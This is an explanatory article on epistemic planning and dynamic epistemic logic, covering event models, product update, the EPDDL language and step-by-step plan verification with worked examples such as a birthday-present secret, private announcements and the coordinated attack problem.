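# Checking Plans That Depend on What Other Agents Know

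## Plans whose success depends on what others know

In artificial intelligence, automated planning means computing a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Epistemic planning extends this to goals and actions that involve knowledge and belief. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) introduces the subject with the example of a mother whose present for her daughter's birthday is waiting at the post office. She wants to have the parcel, to have her husband know that she has it (otherwise he may make the trip for nothing), and to keep her daughter from knowing. The last two parts of this goal concern what people know, and a plan can get her the parcel while failing at either of them.

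Epistemic planning uses dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), a logic of how actions change what agents know, to define precisely what it means for such a plan to work. An agent is any person, robot or program whose knowledge matters to the plan. Once someone has described the starting situation, the actions and the goal in DEL, they can calculate whether the plan works.

### Where a list of facts falls short

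Classical planning, the older and simpler form of planning, describes a situation by listing the facts that are true in it. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the action can be carried out, and effects, which are the facts it adds to the list or removes from it. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions such that each precondition holds when its turn comes and the goal holds after the last action. Classical planning makes the strong assumptions that the planner sees everything relevant, every action has exactly one outcome, and nothing changes unless the planner acts.

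Checking a classical plan means simulating it. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) does this for a version of the parcel example in which a father is the planner. The simulation starts with a list of two facts: he is at home, and the present is at the post office. His plan is to go to the post office, pick up the present, go home and wrap it. Going to the post office requires him to be at home. That fact is on the list, and the action replaces it with the fact that he is at the post office. Picking up the present requires him and the present to be in the same place, which they now are. Checking and updating the list once for each of the four actions leaves him at home with a wrapped present, which satisfies the goal.

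The time this check takes grows slowly because the list can never become longer than the total number of facts in the vocabulary. *DEL planning and some tractable cases* (Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel, 2011) contrasts this feature of classical planning with epistemic planning. Checking a plan of k actions over n facts takes on the order of k × n steps, which is polynomial time, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Finding a plan can take much longer. Bolander notes that with n parcels to fetch there are at least 2ⁿ situations, since each parcel may be at the post office or at home. Checking a plan only requires following a single path through these situations.

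The goal now also requires that the daughter not find out. In this example, she is at home, and people notice the wrapping only if they are in the same place. The father can wrap the present at the post office or at home, but Bolander points out that only the first choice keeps the secret. Under both plans, the father ends up at home with the wrapped present, so no test of those facts can distinguish the plan that works from the one that fails.

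One could add "the daughter knows" to the vocabulary as another fact. This may be enough for a single secret, and some planning systems do translate restricted kinds of epistemic planning into classical planning. But someone must then specify, for every action, when it changes this fact, which depends on where the daughter is and what she already knew. If the plan also depends on whether a spouse knows that the daughter does not know, it needs another fact with its own rules, and there is no limit to the nested facts that might matter. More generally, Löwe and colleagues note that what holds after an epistemic action depends heavily on the situation before it, so a fixed list of additions and deletions will not describe the effect.

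### Origins of the approach

Logic provided the tools for a better description. In *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1998) presented a logical language with operators for actions such as a private announcement to a group or an announcement with suspicious outsiders. In a 1999 report version, Baltag and colleagues identify earlier work by Plaza, Gerbrandy and Groeneveld as special cases, including announcements to groups isolated from everybody else.

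Two groups then independently proposed planning with this logic. Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, gave the approach its name and asked when an algorithm can decide whether a plan exists. Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel looked for cases in which planning takes little computation, and took their example from *Thief*, a computer game in which the player exploits the guards' mistaken beliefs. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge had already planned for epistemic goals in 2002, using a different logic. The field now has a shared input language, EPDDL, and the guideline by Burigana and Fabiano is the official reference for the epistemic planning track of the 2026 International Planning Competition.

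### Worlds, links and nested knowledge

Instead of one list of facts, DEL uses an epistemic state, which consists of a set of possible worlds, each with its own list of true facts, and links between worlds for each agent. One world is marked as the actual world. A link for agent a from world w to world v means that if w were actual, a would consider v possible.

Take the moment when the parent has picked up the parcel and her husband knows it, but the daughter is unsure. Let p stand for "the parent has the parcel". Two worlds are enough to model this situation.

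| World | Is p true? | Worlds the husband considers possible | Worlds the daughter considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (actual) | yes | w₁ | w₁, w₂ |
| w₂ | no | w₂ | w₁, w₂ |

The second row matters even though w₂ is not actual, because the daughter cannot rule w₂ out, and her view of the husband's knowledge depends on what he would know there. In this state, he would know in w₂ that the parcel had not yet been collected. Marking a single world as actual describes the situation as an outside observer who knows everything would see it. Bolander and Andersen also allow states with several marked worlds, which describe the situation as one of the agents sees it.

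An agent knows a statement when it holds in every world that the agent considers possible. With K_a φ for "agent a knows φ", the exact clause is:

K_a φ is true at world w if and only if φ is true at every world to which agent a has a link from w.

The parent's goal is p ∧ K_h p ∧ ¬K_d p, where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", h is the husband and d is the daughter. The first part, p, is true at w₁. The husband's only link from w₁ leads back to w₁, where p is true, so K_h p is true. The daughter has a link from w₁ to w₂, where p is false. This makes K_d p false and ¬K_d p true, so the whole goal holds at w₁.

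Statements about knowledge can be nested. *Planning based on dynamic epistemic logic* (Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel, 2010 preprint) describes a state with the same structure, in which two players stand at a locked door and only one knows the code. It lists several nested statements for the reader to verify. One of these, applied to the parcel example, is K_h ¬K_d K_h p, which means that the husband knows that the daughter does not know that he knows about the parcel. Evaluation works from the inside out, recording the result of each step at both worlds.

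1. K_h p is true at w₁. It is false at w₂, because the husband's only link from w₂ leads to w₂, where p is false.
2. K_d K_h p is false at both worlds, because from either one the daughter has a link to w₂, where step 1 gave false.
3. ¬K_d K_h p is therefore true at both worlds.
4. K_h ¬K_d K_h p is true at w₁, because the husband's only link from there leads to w₁, where step 3 gave true.

The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of K operators nested inside one another. A plain fact has depth 0, each K adds one to the depth of the formula it applies to, and "not" adds nothing. When "and" joins two formulas, the result has the depth of the deeper one. The formula above has depth 3. The parent's goal has depth only 1, because its two K operators are side by side. A condition of depth 0, which mentions facts but nobody's knowledge, is called propositional. Whether a condition is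 propositional greatly affects how much computation planning takes.

Nested formulas also reveal features of a state that the goal does not specify. In both worlds of the parcel state, the husband knows whether p is true, so the daughter knows that he knows. She has not learned the secret, but she knows whom to ask. A parent who wants to prevent this has to add that condition to the goal, because the three original parts hold whether or not she knows whom to ask.

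### Common knowledge

Some plans require common knowledge, which goes beyond any fixed depth of nesting. A statement is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. No formula built from K operators can express this in general, so logicians add a separate operator for it. Common knowledge is still easy to test for. Under Burigana and Fabiano's rule, φ is common knowledge at a world if φ is true at every world reachable from there by following one or more links of any agents in the group, in any order. In the parcel state, it is common knowledge between husband and daughter that he knows whether p is true, because that holds in both worlds. But p itself is not common knowledge, since the daughter's link leads to w₂, where p is false.

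The coordinated attack problem is the standard illustration of how much this demands. Two generals in separate camps can win only if they attack at the same time, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. The first general decides to attack at dawn and sends word. If the messenger arrives, the second general knows the plan, but the first does not know that the second knows. The second can send back a confirmation, but even if it arrives, he will not know that it did. Bolander and colleagues model the exchange in DEL and find that each delivery adds one level of nested knowledge and one more world to a chain of worlds. In the world at the far end of the chain, the first general has never decided to attack, however many messages are delivered.

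After n deliveries, the generals have n levels of "everyone knows", but they never have common knowledge. A plan that needs only a fixed number of levels therefore succeeds after enough messages, while a plan that needs common knowledge cannot succeed by messenger, however long it runs. A public announcement, which everyone hears and sees everyone else hear, can produce common knowledge of a fact in one step. A reviewer who reads "make sure both sides know" in a plan would want to find out whether its author meant a fixed number of levels or common knowledge.

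### Knowledge and belief

The definition of an epistemic state allows agents to be wrong. Whether K_a stands for knowledge or belief depends on which conditions the links satisfy. Each condition corresponds to an axiom, a formula that holds for every φ when the links satisfy that condition. The arrow in the axioms means "if … then".

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning | Condition on an agent's links |
|---|---|---|---|
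| T | K_a φ → φ | What a knows is true | Every world has a link to itself |
| D | K_a φ → ¬K_a ¬φ | What a believes is consistent | Every world has at least one outgoing link |
| 4 | K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | a knows what a knows | If links run from w to v and from v to u, one runs from w to u |
| 5 | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | a knows what a does not know | If links run from w to v and from w to u, one runs from v to u |

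The usual logic of knowledge, S5, has axioms T, 4 and 5. Together they make each agent's links an equivalence relation, so the worlds fall into separate groups and the agent cannot tell apart worlds in the same group. The usual logic of belief, KD45, keeps 4 and 5 but replaces T with the weaker D, which allows false beliefs.

The parcel state above satisfies S5. If we remove the daughter's links to w₁, she considers only w₂ possible from either world, so at w₁ she falsely believes that her mother does not have the parcel. Bolander and colleagues show why this is incompatible with S5. If an agent falsely believes φ at the actual world, then φ is false there, so the actual world cannot be among those the agent considers possible. That world therefore lacks the link to itself that S5 requires. They follow the common practice of using K for both knowledge and belief, so readers have to check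 the links to see whether K guarantees truth.

The parent's goal also holds in this altered state, because ¬K_d p is true whether the daughter is unsure or mistaken. If the parent is willing to keep a secret but not to mislead, she needs a stricter goal, such as ¬K_d p ∧ ¬K_d ¬p, which requires that the daughter have no settled view on whether p is true.

Both logics also idealise agents' reasoning through a further axiom, distribution: an agent who knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, also knows ψ. Agents in these models therefore draw every consequence of what they know, immediately and without error. People often do not, so a secret that fails in the model because the daughter could work it out might survive in practice. A plan may also fail in practice because it relies on a husband to draw an inference that he never makes.

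### Three problems and their cost

Three computational problems are easy to run together in this area, and their costs are very different.

The first is to evaluate a formula in a given epistemic state, as in the four steps above. Each part of the formula needs one pass over the worlds and links, using the results of earlier passes. The total time is therefore polynomial in the size of the state and the formula.

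Plan verification takes as input an initial state, a sequence of actions and a goal. The problem is to decide whether each action can be carried out when its turn comes and whether the goal holds at the end. For the parcel, the input would include the trip, the call to the husband and the wrapping, along with a description of who notices what. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber (2015), in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning*, write the problem as a single formula, ⟨α₁⟩…⟨αⱼ⟩φ, where ⟨α⟩φ means that action α can be carried out and φ holds afterwards. Verification is therefore a special case of model checking, the general task of deciding whether a formula is true in a state. Verification is harder than the first problem because the input doesn't include the final state. The effects of every action have to be accounted for, and an epistemic state, unlike a classical list of facts, can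 grow along the way.

A plan can also fail partway through solely because of what an agent knows or believes. In the *Thief* example of Löwe and colleagues, a guard can ambush the thief only if the thief does not believe that a guard is present. The plan "make a noise, then ambush" fails in every situation, because the noise makes the thief believe that a guard is present.

The third problem, plan existence, is to decide whether, given an initial state, a finite set of available actions and a goal, some sequence of those actions reaches the goal. The sequence can be any length and can repeat actions. The parent faces this problem when she has no plan yet and wonders whether the surprise is possible.

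Computer scientists sort problems like these into classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, including formula evaluation and the verification of classical plans. NP contains problems whose solutions can be short and quick to check, even if finding one takes much longer. An example is deciding whether a propositional formula is true for some assignment of true and false to its variables.

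PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Such an algorithm may run much longer than P allows, because it can reuse the same memory for exponentially many steps. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in PSPACE, and PSPACE-complete if it also belongs to PSPACE. Tom Bylander showed in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists in classical planning is PSPACE-complete, a result that Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber cite. So even when planning doesn't involve knowledge, finding a plan can take far more work than checking one. Part of the reason is that the shortest plan may be exponentially long, and then even a check that is polynomial in the plan's length takes a long time.

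EXPSPACE allows exponential memory and provably contains problems outside PSPACE. Undecidable problems are outside all of these classes because no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however much time and memory it has.

In epistemic planning, evaluating a formula is in P, verifying a plan is PSPACE-hard, and plan existence is undecidable. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) shows that plan existence is undecidable even when actions change no facts and have preconditions of modal depth at most 1. These are worst-case results. The parcel example has only two worlds and a handful of actions, so it can easily be worked out by hand.

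## Describing each action by what happens and who notices

Verifying an epistemic plan requires a description of each of its actions. Besides preconditions and effects, the description has to cover what each agent notices, because the same action can leave agents with different beliefs. DEL represents all of this in an event model, which is structured like an epistemic state but has possible events in place of possible worlds.

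### Event models

An event is one thing that might happen when someone carries out the action. Its precondition is a formula that must hold in a world for the event to occur there. Its postcondition specifies which facts the event changes.

Bolander gives an example of an action that needs two events. The father does not know which of two post offices has the present, so when he tries to pick it up at one of them, he may succeed or fail. The success event has the precondition that he and the present are both at that office, and afterwards he has the present and it is no longer there. The failure event has the precondition that he is there and the present is not, and it changes nothing.

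Links between events represent what agents notice. A link for agent a from event e to event f means that if e occurred, a would consider it possible that f had occurred. The father has no link between success and failure, because he can see whether he has the present. Someone who watched him walk in but not out would have links in both directions.

The description also marks the event that actually occurs, or several events if the outcome depends on something unknown. The father's attempt needs both events marked, because he cannot tell in advance which will occur. Agents can carry out an action in a state if every marked world satisfies the precondition of at least one marked event.

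### Product update

Product update, written s ⊗ α, computes the state that results from carrying out action α in state s. Each world of the new state is a pair (w, e), representing world w after event e. Three clauses define the new state.

1. **Worlds:** the pair (w, e) exists if and only if the precondition of e is true at w.
2. **Links:** agent a has a link from (w, e) to (v, f) if and only if a has a link from w to v and a link from e to f.
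3. **Facts:** a fact is true at (w, e) if e makes it true and false if e makes it false. If e does not affect the fact, it stays as it was at w.

The pair (w, e) is marked if both w and e were marked. In the most general version, the postcondition assigns each fact p a formula, and p is true at (w, e) exactly when that formula was true at w.

The second clause combines what an agent thought before the action with what the agent noticed about it. Because of the first clause, anyone who recognises an event learns that its precondition held. Wrapping the present at home therefore gives the secret away. Bolander's wrapping action requires the father to have the present, so once his daughter sees the wrapping, he has it in every world she still considers possible. Absent agents instead have a link to an event in which nothing happens.

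### Two private announcements

In their 2015 paper on complexity, Bolander and colleagues give a two-step plan for informing two agents, a and b, of a fact p without either learning that the other knows it. In symbols, the goal is K_a p ∧ K_b p ∧ ¬K_a K_b p ∧ ¬K_b K_a p. At the start, p is true, but neither agent knows it. The initial state has an actual world w, where p is true, and a world v, where p is false. From either world, both agents consider both worlds possible.

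The plan's first action, α₁, tells p to a without b noticing. It has two events, and neither changes any fact:

- In e, the actual event, a hears p. The precondition is p, so the announcement is truthful (lies need a different model).
- In f, nothing happens. This event has no precondition, so it can occur in any world.

Agent a can tell the events apart, so its only links are from each event to itself. Agent b has a link from each event to f, so it believes that nothing is happening whichever event occurs.

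Two worlds and two events give four possible pairs. The pair (v, e) drops out because p is false at v, which leaves three worlds.

| World | Is p true? | Worlds a considers possible | Worlds b considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w, e) (actual) | yes | (w, e) | (w, f), (v, f) |
| (w, f) | yes | (w, f), (v, f) | (w, f), (v, f) |
| (v, f) | no | (w, f), (v, f) | (w, f), (v, f) |

The top right entry follows from the second clause. Agent b had links from w to both w and v, but b's only link from e goes to f, so b now considers (w, f) and (v, f) possible. These two worlds form an exact copy of the initial state, and b believes what it would believe if a had heard nothing. At the actual world, K_a p is true and K_b p is false. Agent b also falsely believes that a does not know p, so K must mean belief from here on.

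The plan's other action, α₂, is the same with a and b swapped. Call its events e′, in which b hears p, and f′, in which nothing happens. Three worlds and two events give six pairs, and five survive, because e′ cannot occur at (v, f). The actual world is now (w, e, e′), and the goal can be checked from there:

- Agent a considers only (w, e, f′) possible. There p is true, so K_a p holds. But b has heard nothing in that world and is still unsure about p, so K_a K_b p is false.
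- Agent b considers only (w, f, e′) possible. There p is true, so K_b p holds. But a has heard nothing in that world and is still unsure about p, so K_b K_a p is false.

All four parts of the goal hold, so the plan works.

### Changing only who notices

Suppose the first announcement is public and the rest of the plan is the same. The event model now has a single event e, with precondition p, and each agent has a link from e to itself. Only the pair (w, e) remains after the update. Both agents know p and know that the other knows it, so the last two parts of the goal fail. No later announcement can fix this, because announcements don't change facts and every later world comes from (w, e). This means p is true in all later worlds, so neither agent can become unsure about it.

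Suppose instead that b watches a open a letter that reveals whether p is true, but b cannot read the letter. Event e is as before, but f is now the event in which a reads that p is false, with precondition ¬p. Only a can tell these events apart. The resulting state has two worlds, linked as in the parcel state above, with a as the husband and b as the daughter.

At this point b does not know that a knows p, because b does not know p. The failure appears only after the private announcement to b. Agent b already knew that a had found out whether p was true, so when b learns p, it can conclude that a knows p too. ¬K_b K_a p is now false, while the other three parts hold.

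"Agent b sees someone tell a something, but not what" can also mean that b thinks the message may have had nothing to do with p. Event f then has no precondition, as in the private announcement, but b cannot tell e and f apart. When b learns p, b still considers it possible that a heard something irrelevant and so does not know p. The whole goal holds in this version.

| First action | Second action | Parts of the goal that fail |
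|---|---|---|
| a hears p privately | b hears p privately | none |
| a and b hear p publicly | b hears p privately | ¬K_a K_b p and ¬K_b K_a p |
| b sees a learn whether p is true | b hears p privately | ¬K_b K_a p |
| b sees a get a message that may be irrelevant | b hears p privately | none |
| a hears p privately | a sees b learn whether p is true | ¬K_a K_b p |
| b sees a learn whether p is true | a sees b learn whether p is true | ¬K_a K_b p and ¬K_b K_a p |

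In every row, both agents end up knowing p. A plan written only as "inform a, then inform b" would fit all six rows, so a reviewer could not tell from it whether the goal would hold.

### The usual types of action

Burigana and Fabiano classify actions by whether they change facts and by how well each agent can observe them. Four types cover many ordinary steps in a plan.

| Type | Events | Links | What the modeller assumes |
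|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | The announcement | Everyone: to itself | Everyone hears it, and this is common knowledge |
| Private announcement | The announcement (actual); nothing happens | Recipients: each event to itself. Others: both events to "nothing happens" | The others are sure that nothing happened |
| Semi-private sensing | The observer finds p true; the observer finds p false | Observer: each event to itself. Others: each event to both | The others know that the observer learns whether p is true |
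| Private change of fact | The change (actual); nothing happens | Those who see it: each event to itself. Others: both events to "nothing happens" | The others carry on with their old beliefs |

The private types make the strong assumption that an agent who does not notice an announcement is sure it did not happen. A suspicious agent would have links from the announcement to both events. This difference does not affect the goal above, as the fourth row of the earlier table shows. It would matter if the goal after the first announcement were K_b ¬K_a p, meaning that b believes a does not know p. That goal holds if b is oblivious and fails if b merely suspects that a has heard.

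When one agent changes a fact privately, the agents who don't notice are left with false beliefs about the world as well as about other agents. In Burigana and Fabiano's example, three agents watch a stack of blocks, and one of them moves a block while the other two are not looking. After the update, the agent who moved the block knows its new position, and the other two still believe everything they did before.

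Real actions often mix these types. Bolander models a phone call in which the father asks a post office employee whether the present is there. The two of them hear the whole call, people next to the father hear the question but not the answer, and everybody else believes no call took place. Burigana and Fabiano call an action with these three kinds of audience quasi-private.

Facts can also change without everyone learning the outcome. In *Epistemic Planning*, Bolander (2019) describes sending the messenger in the coordinated attack problem as two possible events. In one, the messenger reaches the second general. This can happen only if the first general has decided to attack and still has the messenger with him. In the other, the messenger is lost, so neither general has him afterwards. Only the first general, who sent the messenger, cannot tell which event occurred.

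Bolander concludes from the phone call and similar cases that it is "far from a trivial matter" to design event models for several agents who each see only part of what happens.

### Writing actions down in EPDDL

Writing event models by hand is repetitive. An announcement that i and j hear but k misses needs a different event model from one that i and k hear but j misses, even though the pattern is the same. EPDDL, the description language that Burigana and Fabiano specify, therefore defines the pattern separately from the agents involved.

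An EPDDL description has three components. An action type library contains the patterns, each of which lists its events, which of them are marked, and the links for each observability type, such as Fully, Partially or Oblivious. A domain contains the actions and the events, with the events' preconditions and effects. Each action inserts events into a pattern. A problem contains the agents, the initial state and the goal. The following domain fragment describes both steps of the two-announcement plan, using a library pattern named `private`.

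```
(:event hear-p
  :precondition (p))

(:event nothing)

(:action tell-privately
  :parameters (?i - agent)
  :action-type (private (hear-p) (nothing))
  :observability-conditions (:and
    (?i Fully)
    (default Oblivious)))
```

The `private` pattern marks its first event as actual. Fully observant agents have a link from each event to itself, and oblivious agents have links from both events to the second. The pattern also requires the second event to have no precondition and no effects, so a modeller can't accidentally let something happen in it. Substituting a for `?i` gives the action α₁, and substituting b gives α₂. For the letter that b cannot read, the modeller would use the `semi-private-sensing` pattern, replace `nothing` with an event whose precondition is `(not (p))`, and make `Partially` the default.

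An abstract event model represents such an action formally, with links that belong to observability types instead of agents. Observability conditions assign each agent exactly one type, which can depend on the state. For example, an agent may be oblivious if distracted and fully observant otherwise. Each agent takes on the links of its assigned type, and product update proceeds as before. Burigana and Fabiano prove that this gives the same result as writing out the ordinary event model for that state by hand, and that every ordinary event model has an abstract version.

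### Common errors and the verdicts they produce

A check can be carried out correctly on a wrong description. Software such as plank, which parses and type-checks EPDDL files, will flag an agent that has no observability condition, but it cannot determine who was in the room.

An action's description can overstate or understate who notices it. If it makes a private step public, the check rejects plans that would have kept a secret and accepts plans that rely on people who never heard the message. This can happen by default in EPDDL, where every action in a domain that names no library is public. If the description treats an eavesdropper as oblivious, the check accepts a plan that gives the secret away.

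Another error is to let agents pass on information they do not have. If the only precondition for "the employee says that the present is here" is that the present is there, the employee can announce it without knowing it. The check will accept a plan that agents could carry out only by a lucky guess. Bolander's phone call example avoids this by making each answer depend on what the employee knows and including a third event for "I don't know".

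In EPDDL, a small omission can make the plan check unreliable. If the modeller forgets to declare the links for an observability type, agents of that type have none. After the action, such an agent a considers no world possible. K_a φ is then true for every φ, including contradictions, because a considers no world possible in which φ is false. As a result, the check accepts any plan to inform this agent and rejects any plan to keep something from them.

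Errors about facts also matter, because any fact that an event does not mention stays as it was. If the event for picking up the present omits that the present leaves the post office, the check accepts an impossible plan in which the mother collects the same present there an hour later.

EPDDL also has two kinds of conditional effect that are easy to confuse. A `when` effect changes a fact if its condition holds and otherwise leaves the fact alone. An `iff` effect gives the fact the same truth value as the condition, so it makes the fact false if the condition is false. The father in Bolander's example can be sure of getting the present by trying the first post office and then the second. Suppose someone writes the effect of each attempt as "he has the present `iff` it is at that office". If he collects the present at the first office, his attempt at the second makes "he has the present"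 false again, and the check rejects a plan that works.

Marking only the hoped-for outcome of a sensing action, one that finds something out, is a mistake. In an example from Burigana and Fabiano's 2022 proposal for the language, Anne reads a letter from a university in front of Bob, and only the event in which she learns that she got in is marked. This works because the only marked world is one where she did get in. But if the state describes Anne's own view before she opens the letter, the world where the university rejected her is also marked, and no marked event can occur there. Reading the letter then fails the check, as if Anne could not do it. The 2026 guideline is to mark both outcomes of a sensing action.

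Finally, the agents may be unsure who is watching. EPDDL determines observability types once, from the state as a whole, and uses them in every world. Suppose the father wraps the present at home without knowing whether his daughter is upstairs, and she is out. She then counts as oblivious even in the worlds he considers possible where she is at home. If the goal requires him to know that she has not found out, the check accepts the plan, although he can't know this. The modeller can avoid the error by using separate events for wrapping the present with her at home and with her out, and giving the father links between them.

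## Running the check step by step

Once the starting state, actions and goal are described precisely, verifying a plan is a calculation. The direct method is to apply the actions in order in the model. Burigana and Fabiano require that each action be applicable in the state the earlier actions produced, and that the goal hold in the final state.

### The procedure

```
state := initial state
for each action in the plan, in order:
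    for each marked world of state:
        if no marked event has a precondition that is true there:
            stop: the plan fails at this action
    state := state ⊗ action
    drop every world that no chain of links reaches from a marked world
    merge bisimilar worlds
if the goal is true at every marked world of state:
    the plan works
otherwise:
    the plan fails at the goal
```

The applicability test concerns only marked worlds. With one marked world and one marked event, the checker only tests whether a single precondition is true in the actual world. Computing the update takes more work because the checker has to evaluate every event's precondition at every world, including the non-actual worlds, which determine what the agents will believe afterwards.

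When a state has several marked worlds, the plan must pass both tests at all of them. Burigana and Fabiano point out that one run can therefore test a plan against several possible starting states. The checker combines these states into one, adding no links between them, and keeps the marked worlds of each. The plan passes this combined check if and only if it would pass from every starting state separately.

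### Keeping the state small

Dropping and merging worlds never change the verdict. They save work, sometimes a great deal of it.

Evaluating a formula means following links outwards from a marked world, so a world that no chain of links reaches cannot affect the result. It cannot affect later results either, because product update links two new worlds only if the worlds they came from were linked in the old state.

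Suppose someone privately tells agent a that p is true, as in the two-announcement plan above, and then repeats the private announcement. The first announcement leaves three worlds, and p is true in two of them. The repetition can occur in those two, and "nothing happens" can occur in all three, which makes five worlds. In two of the five, agent a hears exactly one of the two announcements. No chain of links reaches these two from the actual world, so the checker can drop them, and the remaining three match the state before the repetition. After ten identical announcements, a checker that never dropped worlds would have 1,025 instead of three.

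Merging removes duplicates among the worlds that agents consider possible. Two worlds are bisimilar if the same facts are true in both and, for each agent, every link from either world is matched by a link from the other to a bisimilar world. To find such worlds, a program first groups together all worlds with the same facts. It then splits any group containing two worlds from which some agent's links lead to different sets of groups, and repeats this until no group splits. The program can then merge each group into a single world. This takes polynomial time in the size of the state.

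For an example, start with a single world in which p is true, so that everyone already knows p. Agent b then sees a get a message that either says p or is irrelevant, without seeing which. The update produces two worlds, and b has links between them, so neither is unreachable. But p is true in both, and they differ only in which message arrived. No formula about p, or about anyone's knowledge of p, can express that difference, so the two worlds merge into one. Ten such messages would otherwise produce 1,024 worlds. (If the goal depends on which message arrived, the modeller has to include a fact that records it, and then the worlds stay separate.)

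Merging early is safe because bisimilar states remain bisimilar after the same update. However, some plans produce states that grow exponentially even after merging.

### Two people with consecutive numbers

Bolander and colleagues formalise a puzzle small enough to check by hand. Anne has an even number and Bill an odd one, both between 0 and N. Both know that the numbers are consecutive. Their only allowed action is to announce publicly whether they know the other's number, and the goal is for each to learn the other's number.

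Let N be 6, and let Anne have 2 and Bill 1. There are six worlds, one for each possible pair of numbers. Each person's links connect the worlds in which that person has the same number. Anne, who has 2, cannot tell (2, 1) from (2, 3), and Bill, who has 1, cannot tell (2, 1) from (0, 1). "Anne knows Bill's number" is true at a world if Bill has the same number in every world Anne considers possible from there.

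In the plan, Anne first announces that she does not know Bill's number, and then Bill announces that he knows hers. Each public announcement keeps exactly the worlds where the announced statement is true.

| World (Anne, Bill) | Does Anne know at the start? | Does Bill know after Anne's announcement? | Is the world left at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | yes | world already gone | no |
| (2, 1) (actual) | no | yes | yes |
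| (2, 3) | no | no | no |
| (4, 3) | no | no | no |
| (4, 5) | no | yes | yes |
| (6, 5) | yes | world already gone | no |

At the start, Anne would know Bill's number only if she had 0 or 6, since each of those has only one neighbour in the range. She has 2, so her announcement that she does not know is applicable, and it leaves four worlds. It removes (0, 1), which Bill could not rule out before, so he now knows that Anne has 2 and can announce that he knows her number. His announcement removes the two worlds where he would have 3.

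Two worlds remain, (2, 1) and (4, 5), with no link between them. Anne and Bill each consider only (2, 1) possible, so the goal holds. The checker can drop (4, 5) as unreachable. In the one world left, both numbers are common knowledge.

Anne's statement that she did not know was true when she made it but is false by the end of the plan, so a checker that stored each announcement as a permanent fact would get the plan wrong.

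If Bill speaks first, the plan fails at once, because "Bill knows" is applicable only when he already knows Anne's number. At the start he does not know it in any of the six worlds, since every odd number from 1 to 5 has two even neighbours in the range.

The verdict also depends on the starting numbers. If Anne has 4 and Bill 3, her announcement is still applicable, but Bill then cannot tell (2, 3) from (4, 3), so the plan fails at its second step. A reviewer who knows only that Anne has 2 would mark both (2, 1) and (2, 3). The plan again fails at the second step, because if Bill has 3, he cannot truthfully say that he knows Anne's number.

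An announcement can also be applicable and accomplish nothing. Bolander and colleagues consider N = 2, with Anne's and Bill's numbers unchanged. Only (0, 1) and (2, 1) are possible. Anne knows Bill's number in both worlds, but Bill does not know hers in either. The available true announcements are "Anne knows" and "Bill does not know". Each holds in both worlds, so neither rules out a world. A plan of any length made of these announcements passes every applicability test but never reaches the goal.

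### Reading a failed check

When an action is not applicable, the checker can report which step failed, at which marked world, and which precondition was false there. The reviewer then needs to know whether the precondition failed because of the facts or because of what an agent knows, since each requires a different repair.

A worked example in Burigana and Fabiano's guideline illustrates both causes. Four blocks stand in three columns, and agent a, watching through an overhead camera, sees only the top block of each column. Block 1 is hidden under one of the others. In the plan, another agent announces that it knows block 4 stands directly on the third column. Agent a then looks under block 2 and moves block 4 onto block 1. The move is applicable only if a knows that block 4 is on the third column and that nothing is on top of block 4 or block 1.

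Burigana and Fabiano note that the move depends on the announcement. Without it, agent a cannot rule out that block 1 is under block 4, so the plan would fail because a lacks information, even though block 4 is in the right place. An extra announcement repairs that. But the plan as printed also fails at the move for a factual reason that no announcement could fix. Block 1 has another block on top of it in every world, and nothing in the plan uncovers it, so a cannot know that it is clear. The plan works if block 2 replaces block 1 as the destination in both the move and the goal.

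If a plan fails at the goal because someone does not know a required fact, a chain of links runs from the actual world to a world where that fact is false. Suppose the plan ends after Anne announces that she does not know Bill's number. Bill knows her number, but Anne still has a link to (2, 3), which she has not ruled out.

When a secret gets out, no such chain exists, because the worlds that kept the agent in doubt are gone. To find the cause, the reviewer can evaluate the secrecy condition after each step. The last action before the condition becomes false revealed the secret, although an earlier action may have made this possible. For example, agent b may watch agent a open a letter and later learn its contents.

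A checker has to test a condition after each step when the condition must hold for only part of the plan. The plan for a surprise party ends with the guest knowing about it, so "the guest does not know" cannot be part of the final goal. If the checker tested only whether each action is applicable and whether the final goal is met, it would accept a plan in which someone tells the guest a week early. The checker therefore also has to test the condition in every state before the party.

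### How many messages the goal requires

Each useful announcement in the puzzle removes possible worlds, while messages between the two generals in the coordinated attack add them. For the generals, whether the plan passes the check depends on how many levels of "one knows that the other knows" the goal requires.

Let d mean that the first general, a, has decided to attack at dawn. At the start, d is true, a has the messenger, and the second general, b, does not know whether d is true. Sending a message is the action described earlier, with one event for delivery and one for loss. Bolander and colleagues mark delivery as the actual event, so a plan with n messages describes the case in which all n arrive.

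The states form a chain. In the diagram below, n is the number of messages delivered, square brackets mark the actual world, and each letter names the general who cannot tell the two neighbouring worlds apart. Both generals also have a link from every world to itself.

```
n = 0   [d] –b– not d
n = 1   [d] –a– d –b– not d
n = 2   [d] –b– d –a– d –b– not d
n = 3   [d] –a– d –b– d –a– d –b– not d
```

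Loss has no precondition, so each update keeps a full copy of the old chain, with the messenger gone. Delivery can occur only in the actual world, because that is the only one where d is true and the sender has the messenger. Delivery adds one new world at the front of the chain, and a link for the sender connects it to the copy of the old actual world, where the message was lost.

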